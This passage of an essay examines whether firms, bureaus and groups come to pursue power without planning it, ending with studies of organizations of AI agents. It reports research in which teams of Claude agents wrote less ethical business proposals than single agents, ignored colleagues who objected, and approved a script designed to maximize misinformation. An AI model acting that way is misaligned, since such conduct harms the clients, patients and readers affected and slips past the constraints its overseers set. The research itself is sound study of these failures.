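In Alchian's account the travellers are firms, and profit takes the place of petrol. A firm survives if it makes a profit, whatever its managers intended, and to make a profit it only has to do better than its actual competitors. The environment "adopts" the firms that happen to suit it. Alchian gave the example of a rise in wages after which every employer says he has not changed the size of his workforce. The firms that happened to use fewer workers and more machinery now have lower costs and a better chance of survival, so the industry shifts towards machinery anyway. The accuracy standard could have affected the meter trade in the same way. Companies that already owned a testing laboratory would have survived it, even if none of them had lobbied for it or foreseen its effect.

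A firm could last for a century by luck. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. In the example, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. To judge whether a long-lived company survived because of foresight, we would need to know how many companies started out alongside it and what risks they took.

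Alchian did not believe that business people act at random, so he added two kinds of purposeful behaviour to the model, trial and error and imitation. Managers who can't tell which action will be most profitable copy what successful firms seem to share, such as a customary mark-up on costs. Some copy badly and innovate by accident. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

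Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed this comparison in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Their theory centres on routines, a firm's regular ways of doing things, from setting prices to deciding what research to fund. A firm's routines persist as its staff come and go. Profitable firms expand, so their routines govern a growing share of the industry, while firms that do badly look for new routines. The Ardley lawyers' habit of writing to every possible infringer is a routine, and it will spread if Ardley grows, whether or not anyone there has considered its effect on the market.

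Economists disagree about how closely selection imitates planning. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of how Alchian came to his theory, notes that evolutionary economists value his article as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the idea that firms maximize profits. The mainstream reading fits if competition is so severe that only the best possible firms survive. Alchian's own text suggests a looser imitation, because firms only have to beat their actual rivals to survive.

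### Foreseen power and selected power

Ardley could have come to dominate its trade in at least two ways. In one, the managing director sees at the start that a strict standard would weaken her rivals, and asks the lobbyists to press for it for that reason. This is foreseen power, which is what Carlsmith means by power-seeking. In the other, several meter companies have different habits. Some support strict standards because their engineers are proud of accuracy, while others never talk to the government. The strict standard happens to pass, the companies that suit it survive, and one of them ends up with most of the market through selection, without anyone having sought that power.

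Results reached with and without a plan can look alike for years, but they should differ in certain circumstances. A manager who understands what power is for can accept a loss now to gain control later, even if no company has tried it before. Alchian compared trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of its own rock, but to reach the top of the mound it might first have to go down, and it has no reason to do so. Selection among many firms partly avoids this problem because some firms start from different positions, but many firms fail in the process. Selection also needs a large and varied population, which is one reason to expect more of it among shops and restaurants than among states.

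A planner also reacts differently when a plan is blocked. If the government repealed the standard, a managing director who had used it to weaken her rivals would look for another way to do so, while lobbyists who only wanted to avoid a redesign would be content, since Ardley's meters would still be legal. The remedies differ too. Replacing an ambitious director may end a plan, but replacing everyone at a company that selection has favoured leaves in place its routines and the conditions that rewarded them, so a government that wanted a different result would do better to change those conditions.

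Many real cases combine some foresight with unplanned effects. Other companies may notice that Ardley is doing well and copy its habit of supporting strict standards, expecting to do well too. They may then gain power that nobody foresaw, without working out why the practice helps.

### How a state can grow without a plan for its growth

Government offices seldom go bankrupt, so profits have little effect on which ones survive, but officials' pursuit of larger budgets can make them grow. According to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), welfare economists in the 1960s usually assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures. William Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed instead that officials try to get the largest possible budget for their own bureau. He argued that salary, reputation, power and patronage all tend to rise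 with the budget, as does the ability to make changes, so even a public-spirited official would want a larger one.

Niskanen also assumes that a bureau offers its sponsor, usually a legislature, a whole year's output for a year's budget, rather than selling its services one at a time. The sponsor can only accept or reject the offer.

Suppose that Q units of a service are worth 100Q − 0.5Q² to the sponsor and that each unit costs 60 to produce. An extra unit is then worth about 100 − Q. The sponsor would like 40 units, the point where an extra unit is worth the 60 it costs. Those units are worth 3,200 and cost 2,400, which leaves a surplus of 800.

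The bureau can ask for as much as the whole output is worth, because the sponsor would otherwise get nothing. The total value is greatest at 100 units, which are worth 5,000, but they would cost 6,000 to produce, so the bureau could not deliver them for that budget. The most it can deliver is the output at which value just covers cost:

100Q − 0.5Q² = 60Q, so Q = 80.

The bureau gets a budget of 4,800 and spends all of it on 80 units, twice as many as the sponsor would have chosen. The last unit costs 60 and is worth only 20, and the second 40 units lose the 800 that the first 40 gained, so no surplus remains. An auditor would find no waste, because every unit was produced at the lowest possible cost.

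| Conditions | Sponsor's best output | Bureau's output | Bureau's budget | Lowest cost of that output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value 100Q − 0.5Q², unit cost 60 | 40 | 80 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Demand rises: value 110Q − 0.5Q², unit cost 60 | 50 | 100 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Cost falls: value 100Q − 0.5Q², unit cost 40 | 60 | 100 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

When demand rises, the bureau's output grows by 20 units, though the sponsor would have wanted only 10 more. When the unit cost falls to 40, the bureau can produce the output that gives it the largest budget and have 1,000 left over. It then has no reason to economize or to find out what its services need to cost, so Niskanen expected the familiar kind of waste. A private monopoly, by contrast, produces too little. With the first row's demand and costs and a single price for all customers, it would sell only 20 units, at 80 each.

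Suppose that ten bureaus each face the conditions in the first row. Together they spend 48,000, twice the 24,000 the legislature would have chosen. Nobody has planned this growth of the state, although each bureau head has planned the growth of one bureau, and the ten may well regard each other as rivals for money. Other people also help to enlarge the state without meaning to. Suppliers lobby for the programmes they serve to avoid losing business. Reformers merge bureaus that do similar work. Niskanen thought such mergers would make matters worse, because a legislature can bargain harder when one bureau could take over another's job.

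The state could grow even if no official wanted the largest possible budget. Allison observed that organizations start from last year's budget and adjust it a little, and that they tend to continue programmes after the costs exceed the benefits. He wrote that the Air Force tried to avoid, among other things, any year without a budget increase and any fall in its share of military spending. When the first Kennedy budget gave it about 4 percent more money but a smaller share, it protested loudly. If every agency insists on a little more than last year and usually gets it, total spending rises every year.

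Niskanen's result depends on the bargain he assumed. John Conybeare objected in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that it holds only if the bureau can charge its sponsor the full value of every unit, as a seller could if he knew the most each customer would pay. If the legislature knows that the unit cost is 60, pays exactly that, and decides how many units to buy, it will buy 40, and the bureau's budget will be 2,400, even if its head wants 4,800. In their own bargaining model, Miller and Moe found that budget-maximizing officials do not necessarily cause too much output, and that the growth of government depends mainly on how the legislature organizes itself and supervises the bureaus.

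Niskanen revised his theory in 1975. In the new version, as adambrown.info's *Niskanen* summarizes it, members of a congressional committee choose to sit on it because they care about its subject. They therefore also want more output than Congress as a whole does, although they want the bureau to produce it efficiently, so both the bureau and the committee favour a large budget. Niskanen suggested testing the 1968 model by comparing bureaus with private firms that do similar work, such as public hospitals with private ones, and economists have since tested it in several ways, with mixed results. His model shows that a state could grow larger than its legislature wants without anyone planning it, but not how often this happens.

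### What breaks plans up

Managers' interests can push an organization to grow, but they also make it harder for the organization to follow a plan. Economists call this the agency problem. People who act on behalf of others have their own aims, and those they act for cannot watch them all the time. If the head of Ardley's finance office earns a bonus for each purchase she completes, she may buy a company whose legal problems will take the legal office years to resolve. The chief lobbyist may exaggerate the threat of new regulation because his office would shrink without that threat.

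Bargaining between offices can also leave an organization with a policy that no office would have chosen. Allison compared a government to a chess player whose moves we see only on a screen. We would at first assume that one person was trying to win. After several games we might suspect a loose alliance of organizations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or several players with different goals who share control of the pieces and bargain over each move. One of these players might let a knight fall because the loss leaves his own rook as the main defender of the king.

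Each suspicion corresponds to one of Allison's three models of government. In the rational policy model, a nation chooses the action that best serves its goals. In the organizational process model, large organizations produce actions by following standard procedures, which leaders can disturb but seldom control. In the bureaucratic politics model, actions result from bargaining among officials.

Allison applied the models to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On September 19, American intelligence leaders concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. A week earlier, an agent on the island had seen the rear of one on a highway, but agents' reports usually took nine to twelve days to arrive, and this one reached CIA headquarters on September 21. The United States seems to have ignored its own evidence only if it is treated as a single mind. Spy planes could have found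 the missiles sooner, but one had recently gone down over China, and the State Department feared the political consequences of losing another. A committee therefore kept the flights to the edges of Cuba and concentrated them on the eastern half. The missiles were in the west, and a plane did not photograph them until October 14. According to Allison, every part of the system had worked about as well as usual.

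This is one case, and scholars have criticized Allison's analysis of it. *Rethinking Allison's Models* concludes that all three models need substantial reformulation. Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of the article and found that it still did not explain the crisis. Still, the example shows that a fact can be in an organization's files, or on its way there, without anyone being able to use it. An outsider who predicts an organization's behaviour from everything its members know will often overestimate the organization.

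Routines also limit what a leader can choose. According to Allison, in 1914 the Russian Tsar could order full mobilization or none at all, because his army had no procedure for a partial one. Franklin Roosevelt complained that trying to change the American Navy was like punching a feather bed, which ends up just as it was before.

Ardley's managing director could run into the same trouble if she adopted the journalist's history as a plan. Suppose she decides to drive out the last rivals by selling meters below cost for two years. The finance office, whose bonuses depend on annual returns, finds reasons to delay. The lawyers will not put the purpose in writing, and the lobbyists worry about their friends in the ministry. The plan may well fail where ten years of unplanned growth succeeded, because that growth never required any office to do anything it didn't already want to do.

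## Laboratory experiments with markets and human groups

Hayek thought that prices could solve a problem too large for any one mind, and Alchian thought that an industry could adapt even if none of its managers did. Their arguments leave open how clever the people in a market have to be. This is hard to test in real markets because an observer doesn't know what each buyer would have been willing to pay. In the laboratory, economists set these values themselves. They tell each buyer privately what a unit is worth to her and pay her the difference between that value and the price she negotiates. Each seller gets a private cost and keeps whatever he earns above it. The experimenter can then compare what the traders achieve with the best possible result.

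Suppose three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 4, and three sellers have costs of 3, 5 and 9. If the first buyer buys from the first seller, they gain a total of 7. The price affects only how they split that gain. The total gain is highest, at 10, when the second buyer also buys from the second seller, which adds 3. The third buyer and third seller should not trade, since the good would cost 9 to supply and be worth only 4 to the buyer.

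Now suppose that the buyer who values the good at 8 gets to the cheapest seller first, for a gain of 5. The buyer with 10 then buys from the seller with a cost of 9, for a gain of 1. The remaining buyer and seller cannot trade without a loss, so the total is 6. Allocative efficiency is the gain achieved as a share of the best possible gain, here 60 percent. It would be 50 percent if all three buyers traded (10 from 9, 8 from 5 and 4 from 3), although nobody would lose money. A planner who knew all six numbers could avoid both outcomes. A single price between 5 and 8 would also avoid them, because only the two buyers with the highest values and the two sellers with the lowest costs would want to trade at it. But each trader knows only one of the numbers, and someone still has to find such a price.

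### Traders that bid at random

After the stock market crash of 1987, which the press blamed on computer trading, Shyam Sunder taught a course on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University. His students traded with one another and then wrote programs to trade for them. They wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and Dan Gode wrote one whose strategy took a single line of code. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) reports that a market of twelve copies of this program did about as well as the students, with an efficiency of around 99 percent. Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result and found many bugs, but none that changed it.

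The experiment, published in 1993, used a continuous double auction, in which any buyer can announce a bid and any seller can announce an asking price at any time. When a bid and an asking price meet or cross, the buyer and seller trade at whichever price came first, and the bidding starts again. According to Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, each market had twelve traders, either business students or programs. One kind of program picked prices at random from 1 to 200, even at a loss. The other picked at random only from prices that would not cause it a loss. Neither kind remembered or learned anything or tried to make a profit. The students had four minutes to trade, and the programs had thirty seconds.

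Gode and Sunder ran five markets with different values and costs. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces their average efficiencies, in percent:

| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Random, no losses | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| People | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

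The programs that could not trade at a loss scored within a percentage point of the people in the first four markets and about seven points higher in the fifth. The unconstrained programs did worse, by widely varying amounts. They trade at almost any price, so their score depends mainly on how much harm the wrong trades do.

The small example helps to explain why the no-loss rule achieves so much. Suppose that no seller may ask more than 10. The seller whose cost is 3 then asks a random price between 3 and 10. A random bid by the buyer who values the good at 10 will be high enough 35 percent of the time. The chance falls to 22 percent for the buyer who values it at 8, and to less than 2 percent for the buyer who values it at 4 and never bids more than that. The seller whose cost is 9 can trade only with the buyer who values the good at 10, whose bid will be high enough 5 percent of the time.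 Bad matches can still happen, but the traders who ought to trade with each other are much more likely to do so first.

Sunder and Gode also worked out a harder case mathematically, in which one buyer and one seller should trade, and an unlimited number of others should not trade but might get in the way. Expected efficiency never fell below about 80 percent.

### Whether prices converge

Gode and Sunder also said that the constrained programs' prices converged to the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers will supply. This claim has not held up well. Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetrical, and that probability theory predicts how far. Snashall and Cliff (2019) explain in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* that the 1993 experiment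 happened to use supply and demand curves for which the expected price of a random trade equals the equilibrium price. The two prices would differ if, for example, one of the curves were flat.

Suppose ten sellers each have a cost of 50 and five buyers each value the good at 100. The equilibrium price is 50, because at any higher price all ten sellers would want to sell and only five could. Random traders don't undercut each other on purpose, so they would trade at prices scattered between 50 and 100, with an average far above 50. Each trade would still create a total gain of 50, so the market would be perfectly efficient once all five buyers had bought, but the sellers would have kept money that competition should have given to the buyers. People do not always reach the equilibrium price in such a market either. When Vernon Smith, the economist who pioneered these experiments, tried a flat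 supply curve, prices stabilized above equilibrium.

Gode and Sunder saw prices narrow within each trading period, and the cause is mechanical. In the example with six traders, the first trade could take place at any price from 3 to 10. If it is between the buyer with 10 and the seller with 3, the only profitable trade left is between the buyer with 8 and the seller with 5, and its price must fall in the equilibrium range of 5 to 8. The last price is close to equilibrium because the traders who could have agreed on a more extreme one have left.

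Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, removed this effect. Whenever a participant used up a value or cost, or left it unused for two minutes, the software passed it to somebody else, so supply and demand never ran down. Sixteen students traded for two to three hours in each of three experiments. In the first stretch of trading, the theory predicted a price of 55 to 60. The average price fell from 81.2 over the first hundred trades to 63.4 over the last 93, and the variance fell from 85.5 to 6.5. When the experimenters changed the values without telling anybody, prices moved towards the new equilibrium. Programs trading at random made about 1.5 million trades under each set of conditions, and their prices never settled.

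Traders therefore seem to need some learning, but not much, for prices to settle. Cliff and Bruten gave their own traders a simple rule for adjusting their profit margins after seeing which offers succeeded, and the results came much closer to those of people. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, compared how widely prices varied within a trading period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 for the constrained random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that used past offers to estimate how likely a given price was to be accepted.

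### How much of the work the market does

Gode and Sunder attributed the high efficiency to "market discipline", since the constrained programs had neither intelligence nor a profit motive. Gjerstad and Shachat object that the no-loss rule is a constraint on the trader that no market could impose. A market can refuse a bid from a buyer who doesn't have the money. But to stop her from paying more than the good is worth to her, the organizers would need to know that private value and take away any cash she had beyond it. Sunder replies, in effect, that the rule is so weak that it barely differs from the market's own requirement that people settle their debts.

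Gjerstad and Shachat have the stronger argument, since the programs in the experiment follow the rule only because it was written into them. Still, refusing a bad deal takes very little intelligence. A market may also enforce some of this discipline over time, as in Alchian's account, because a business that keeps buying for more than it can sell for will run out of money, though the unconstrained programs did not face that risk.

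Experiments with human rather than random traders also provide evidence of the market's contribution. Gjerstad and Shachat recall that in the 1940s Edward Chamberlin had people meet at random and bargain privately. Prices were erratic, and the traders obtained only part of the possible gain. Smith then had people announce their bids and asking prices to everyone, and prices soon approached equilibrium. Both experiments used people, so the trading rules probably account for much of the difference.

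The finding that still holds is that, in a single market with publicly announced offers, traders who merely refuse to lose money can come close to the allocation of goods an informed planner would choose. A good overall result is therefore poor evidence that the parts of a system plan, or even that they have goals. The traders' behavior does affect whether the market reaches the right price and how buyers and sellers share the gain.

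Even this claim applies only to simple conditions. Ladley reports that efficiency drops when traders take part in several connected markets, as they do in most real trade, including the tin trade in Hayek's example. Prices may also be badly wrong when people can resell what they buy. In one common experiment, people trade an asset that pays a dividend after each period and that the experimenter buys back at the end for a fixed price. The asset's underlying value falls steadily as fewer dividends remain, but its price often rises well above that value and then crashes.

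Selection for a successful strategy can also make a market less efficient. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* describes a 1990 tournament to which researchers and people from industry submitted 30 trading programs. The winning program waited while others negotiated, then took the deal when a bid and an asking price were close. In later simulations, where more profitable programs became more common, the winner spread until most traders were using it. Efficiency then fell because too few traders were left to do the negotiating that it exploited.

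Traders cannot build up power in any of these markets. Gode and Sunder gave them fresh values and costs each period, so a seller could not use the profit from one period to buy out a rival in the next. Efficiency also does not measure how the gains are divided. A market could be 100 percent efficient in every period while one seller kept most of the profit and, if profits carried over, eventually took over the trade.

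### Groups that compete harder than individuals

Markets connect people who act for themselves, but a company's staff decide things together and deal with other groups. Psychologists have studied such dealings with games such as one in which two sides each choose whether to share or to grab. If both share, each gets 3 dollars, and if both grab, each gets 1. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each side earns more by grabbing, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both share than if both grab. The psychologists compare how two individuals play against each other with how two groups play.

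Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, combined 130 such comparisons and found that groups were generally more competitive than individuals. They explain this by greater greed, here the hope of getting 5 instead of 3, and greater fear of getting nothing instead of 1. The difference was larger when the members made one decision for the whole group, when the participants could talk freely, and when the conflict of interest was severe. It was smaller when the experimenter had the opponent respond in kind than when the opponent always cooperated or could choose freely.

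Companies and governments often meet the first three conditions, since they decide as groups, talk constantly and sometimes have a great deal at stake. But they also deal with the same rivals for years, and a cheated rival can retaliate, which is closer to the condition that made the difference smaller. So the laboratory results do not clearly predict how they will behave.

It is also unclear why groups compete more than individuals. In a game played once, a player who cares only about money should grab, and groups may simply be better at working this out. In that case they would resemble the single-minded agent of economic theory more closely than individuals do. Or people may become more hostile or suspicious in a group, which would affect their behavior even when grabbing doesn't pay. In either case, grabbing 5 dollars doesn't make a group better able to grab the next 5, so the games measure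 competition but don't test whether groups seek power as a means to something else.

### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern in a single statistical factor, general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave the groups puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming tasks. According to a Harvard Kennedy School summary, there were 192 groups, some of which worked for up to five hours. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and this general ability was not strongly related to the average or highest intelligence of their members.

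Other studies have confirmed the pattern. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* used different tasks and found that a single factor explained 49 percent of the variation in scores among groups that met in person and 41 percent among groups that communicated online by text. It is less certain how useful the factor is and what produces it. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined results from 857 groups and found that the factor had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on other tasks, so it accounted for about 7 percent of the variation between groups. All but four of the studies did not control for the members' own intelligence.

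Woolley and colleagues had proposed that groups did best when their members took turns in conversation and read other people's feelings well, and when they included more women. *High-performing teams* reports no significant relationship between collective intelligence and any of these three factors. It also cites earlier analyses in which the average intelligence of a group's members correlated at 0.31 with the group's performance, slightly higher than the figure Rowe and colleagues found for the collective factor. The two figures come from different sets of groups, so they are only roughly comparable, but they give little reason to think that a group's general ability is separate from its members' abilities.

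Even a strong collective factor would not mean that groups are "superintelligent" in Hanson's sense. The factor compares groups with one another, so it could exist even if every group did worse than its best member would have done alone. It also measures how well groups do tasks that someone else has set, not whether they would form aims of their own.

### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team called the World, which anybody could join. More than 50,000 people did. Each side had a day per move, and the World played the move that received the most votes. A few strong young players, including Irina Krush, recommended moves, and participants discussed them on a message board. Kasparov won after 62 moves and about four months.

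The World played far better than its typical voter, who would have lost to Kasparov much sooner. But the advisers' recommended moves may explain this, and nobody had Krush and the other advisers play a similar game without the voters to measure how much the crowd added. A single game against the strongest player in the world is also weak evidence of how the World would have done against a merely very good one.

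Having more people probably helps less in chess than in checking a long list of addresses. Thousands of people can examine different lines of play at the same time, but somebody has to compare what they find and choose. A vote picks the move that the most people find convincing, and the best move in a hard position may be one that few of them understand. Voting on each move separately also makes it hard to keep to a plan, much as it did for the directors of the bakery chain. One plurality may begin an attack that another abandons the next day. A company would more likely pay its best analysts and give one person the final decision, so the game tests voting more than organization. Its result is consistent with Arbital's view that companies gain most over individuals where many people can work in parallel.

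The World was much larger than any group in the laboratory experiments and lasted far longer, but the organizers chose its aim, and winning would have brought it no money, members or authority to use in another game. An experiment to test whether groups of people come to seek lasting power would have to let them keep what they won, spend it on absorbing rivals, and change their aims, and it would probably have to run for months. That would be expensive with people and considerably cheaper with teams of AI agents.

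## Experiments with organizations and markets of AI agents

Researchers can run experiments on organizations of AI agents that economists cannot run on companies. Each agent is a language model with a role and some means of acting, such as sending emails or running code. Researchers can run the organization hundreds of times, give every copy of the model the same instructions, read everything the copies write to one another, and have one copy do the same task alone to see what the organization adds or takes away.

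Such experiments could show that a group has a goal of its own, in that it keeps steering towards an outcome none of its members was after, as the actor and critic did. A less surprising result would be that a group has lost a constraint its members would respect if they worked alone. Suppose a courier firm wants faster deliveries. The route planner sets tight schedules and assumes that drivers will refuse any they can't finish legally, while the drivers assume that the planner has allowed for the speed limit. The drivers start to speed, even though the firm's goal is still just faster deliveries.

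### A consultancy and a software team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They call a system an AI organization if its agents have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. In the main experiments, every agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.1, now an older model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a published document that it calls a constitution, and Shen and colleagues count departures from it as misalignment, without claiming to measure ethics more broadly.

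In ten of the tasks, the agents work at a consultancy. A client asks for a business proposal, and the request invites the kind of conduct for which a US federal agency has taken action against a real company. In one task, the client is a regional bank that wants more customers and higher profits. Regulators said Countrywide Financial had pursued these goals through discriminatory lending. The team has managers, specialists such as a cost analyst, and interns who each do one job, such as searching the web. The agents email the colleagues on their contact lists, and one agent writes the final proposal.

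The other two tasks are software projects. A project manager splits the work into tickets, and coding agents write the parts and ask one another for approval. One team builds a system that recommends 50 news articles and tries to maximize views. Some articles are fake, and the experimenters gave those more views on average. The other team writes a rule for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one, so a cheaper rule tends to miss more cases.

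Shen and colleagues gave every result one score for business goals and another for ethics. In the software tasks, they ran the code and counted views, fake articles, costs and missed cases. In the consultancy tasks, a language model scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on business criteria from a consulting competition, such as innovation and cost savings, and on ethics criteria from Claude's constitution, such as dignity and non-discrimination. To keep the comparison fair, the single consultant received the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing.

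On average across all tasks, the organizations did better than single agents at the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale. They also refused more often, and refusals received full marks for ethics, but a gap of 2.27 points remained when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. For a client who wanted to sell more painkillers, single agents scored 5.16 and organizations 3.42.

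A language model might reward cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which came from teams. The raters judged what each proposal would do if carried out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents' proposals 0.72 on average and the organizations' 0.38, while the language model gave 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, and agreed with the model only moderately (a correlation of 0.57), but they found a gap in the same direction and nearly as large.

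### How the constraints got lost

The transcripts suggest two mechanisms. One is the division of labour. Consultants with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those assigned a financial projection or a web search did their part without considering them. A single agent handled the whole problem and always discussed the ethics. Similarly, 30 of the 50 single agents that built the news system combined a model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, whereas 37 of the 50 teams relied on a model alone. Each coder in a team had a ticket for part of the system, and none of the tickets was about misinformation.

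The second mechanism concerns agents that did object. In the consultancy, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore heard mainly from those willing to help, so the proposal could be harmful without any agent wanting it to be. Alchian described a similar kind of selection among firms. In the software team, the reviewers were too accommodating. One agent designed an evaluation script that would maximize misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had already written a more balanced algorithm but approved the script without mentioning the conflict.

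These teams lost constraints but showed no sign of acquiring goals of their own in this experiment. The client or the product description supplied the aim, and the team pursued it more single-mindedly than one agent would have. No team tried to win more clients, keep itself running or gain anything useful for a later task. They had little opportunity to, since each task ended with one proposal or one program.

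The gap also depends on the model. Shen and colleagues varied the structure of the consultancy, sampling 90 organizations of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and this made little difference. Replacing Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5 made a large one. The table shows how far the organizations fell behind single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
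|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The organizations' business advantage also almost disappeared in the first two settings, falling from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancy. In the news system, the newer model made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models mostly did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and teams of GPT-5-mini did worse at the business goals than single agents because they could not reliably send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues also marked the GPT models against OpenAI's published rules and found differences in only some scenarios. An organization of AI agents can therefore behave worse than its members, but does not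 always do so.

### Rivals with a veto

A company might respond to these failures by adding people whose job is to reject flawed work. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, argue that this also works for AI agents. They work at Isotopes AI, which built the system they describe, in which more than 50 agents analyse financial data. They think opposing incentives produce coherence, which they define as "the quality of forming a unified whole". One agent pushes for completeness, another for a practical solution and a third for correctness, and work moves forward only when all of them accept it.

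A planner agent reads the user's request, divides the work into steps, and writes down what a successful result must contain. The user approves the plan. Other agents write and run the code, and critics compare the results with the planner's criteria. A critic can reject the work, and the team then tries again with the same plan. The critics run on models from a different company than the agents they check, because two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake.

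In one test the agents matched nine invoices from three suppliers against a company's expense records. The critic noticed that the extracted data lacked invoice numbers, dates or amounts, and the teams needed four attempts to fix this for one supplier and two for each of the others. They eventually matched eight invoices and correctly reported that the payment for the ninth was still pending. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues say their system catches over 90 percent of errors before users see them, but takes extra time and computing.

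This result is compatible with what Shen and colleagues found, though it looks like the opposite. The rivals check work against criteria written down beforehand, but in the consultancy and the software team, nobody had written the missing constraints into the subtasks. A critic that checks invoice numbers would have no reason to stop a well-calculated plan for selling painkillers to addicts. The power to reject work was not enough either, because the reviewers in Shen and colleagues' software team had it but seldom used it to question a design.

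The rivals also provide little evidence about whether a group can plan without a planner, because their system has a planner and a person approves its plan. The system is coherent in the sense that its results pass every check. A comparison with a superintelligent planner would require a different kind of coherence, serving one consistent set of goals over time.

### A group that predicts its own future

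Some groups may work together more closely than a list of their members' actions would suggest. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to measure this with a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot talk or see one another's guesses, and they don't know the size of the group.

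Suppose the target is 253. If all ten agents reason alike and name the same number, the total is always a multiple of ten, and the group can swing between 250 and 260 forever. To reach 253, they have to name different numbers, such as seven naming 25 and three naming 26, without being able to agree on who names which.

Riedl's measure uses mutual information, written I, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces one's uncertainty about another. Let V be the group's error, its total minus the target, and let Xₖ be agent k's guess compared with an equal share of the target. The score is

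S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

The first term measures how much information the group's present error gives about its next one. The second adds up the information each agent's guess gives about that next error separately. If S is positive, the group as a whole carries information about its future that the agents individually do not. For example, if two agents each say "high" or "low" and the next result depends only on whether they agreed, it can be predicted perfectly from both answers but not at all from either one alone. The score can miss coordination because it subtracts information shared by several agents once for each agent.

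Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. One contained only the rules, another gave every agent a personality and an occupation, and the third also told the agents to think about what the others might do. With all three, the scores were higher overall than after Riedl shuffled the data to break the links between agents. The evidence comes from pooling many games, since only about 3.5 percent of single games passed the usual 5 percent significance threshold, no more than expected by chance.

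The third set of instructions had the clearest effect. The combined guesses of any three agents helped predict the group's next error only with these instructions. The agents also settled into more distinct and stable roles, although nobody had assigned any. However, the groups did not succeed significantly more often, and the guesses of three agents predicted the group's error no better than those of the best two, so the coordination was fairly simple.

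High scores do not show that a group has a goal. The groups that received only the rules scored well above zero even though their behaviour stayed nearly chaotic, and in every case the goal of hitting the target came from the instructions. Riedl notes that similar structure appears in very simple systems and does not require sophisticated thought. The score helps determine whether agents form one system. Finding out what that system is trying to do would require changing its circumstances and seeing whether it adapts, as in the causal test of collective agency. Riedl also used only one game, which suits the measure unusually well.

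### How group size changes what a group settles on

A group can also develop a preference that its members lack. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), two agents picked at random from a larger group each choose one of two words, such as "her" or "his". Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't, and each remembers its recent encounters. There is no reward for agreeing on a single word as a group, but most groups eventually do.

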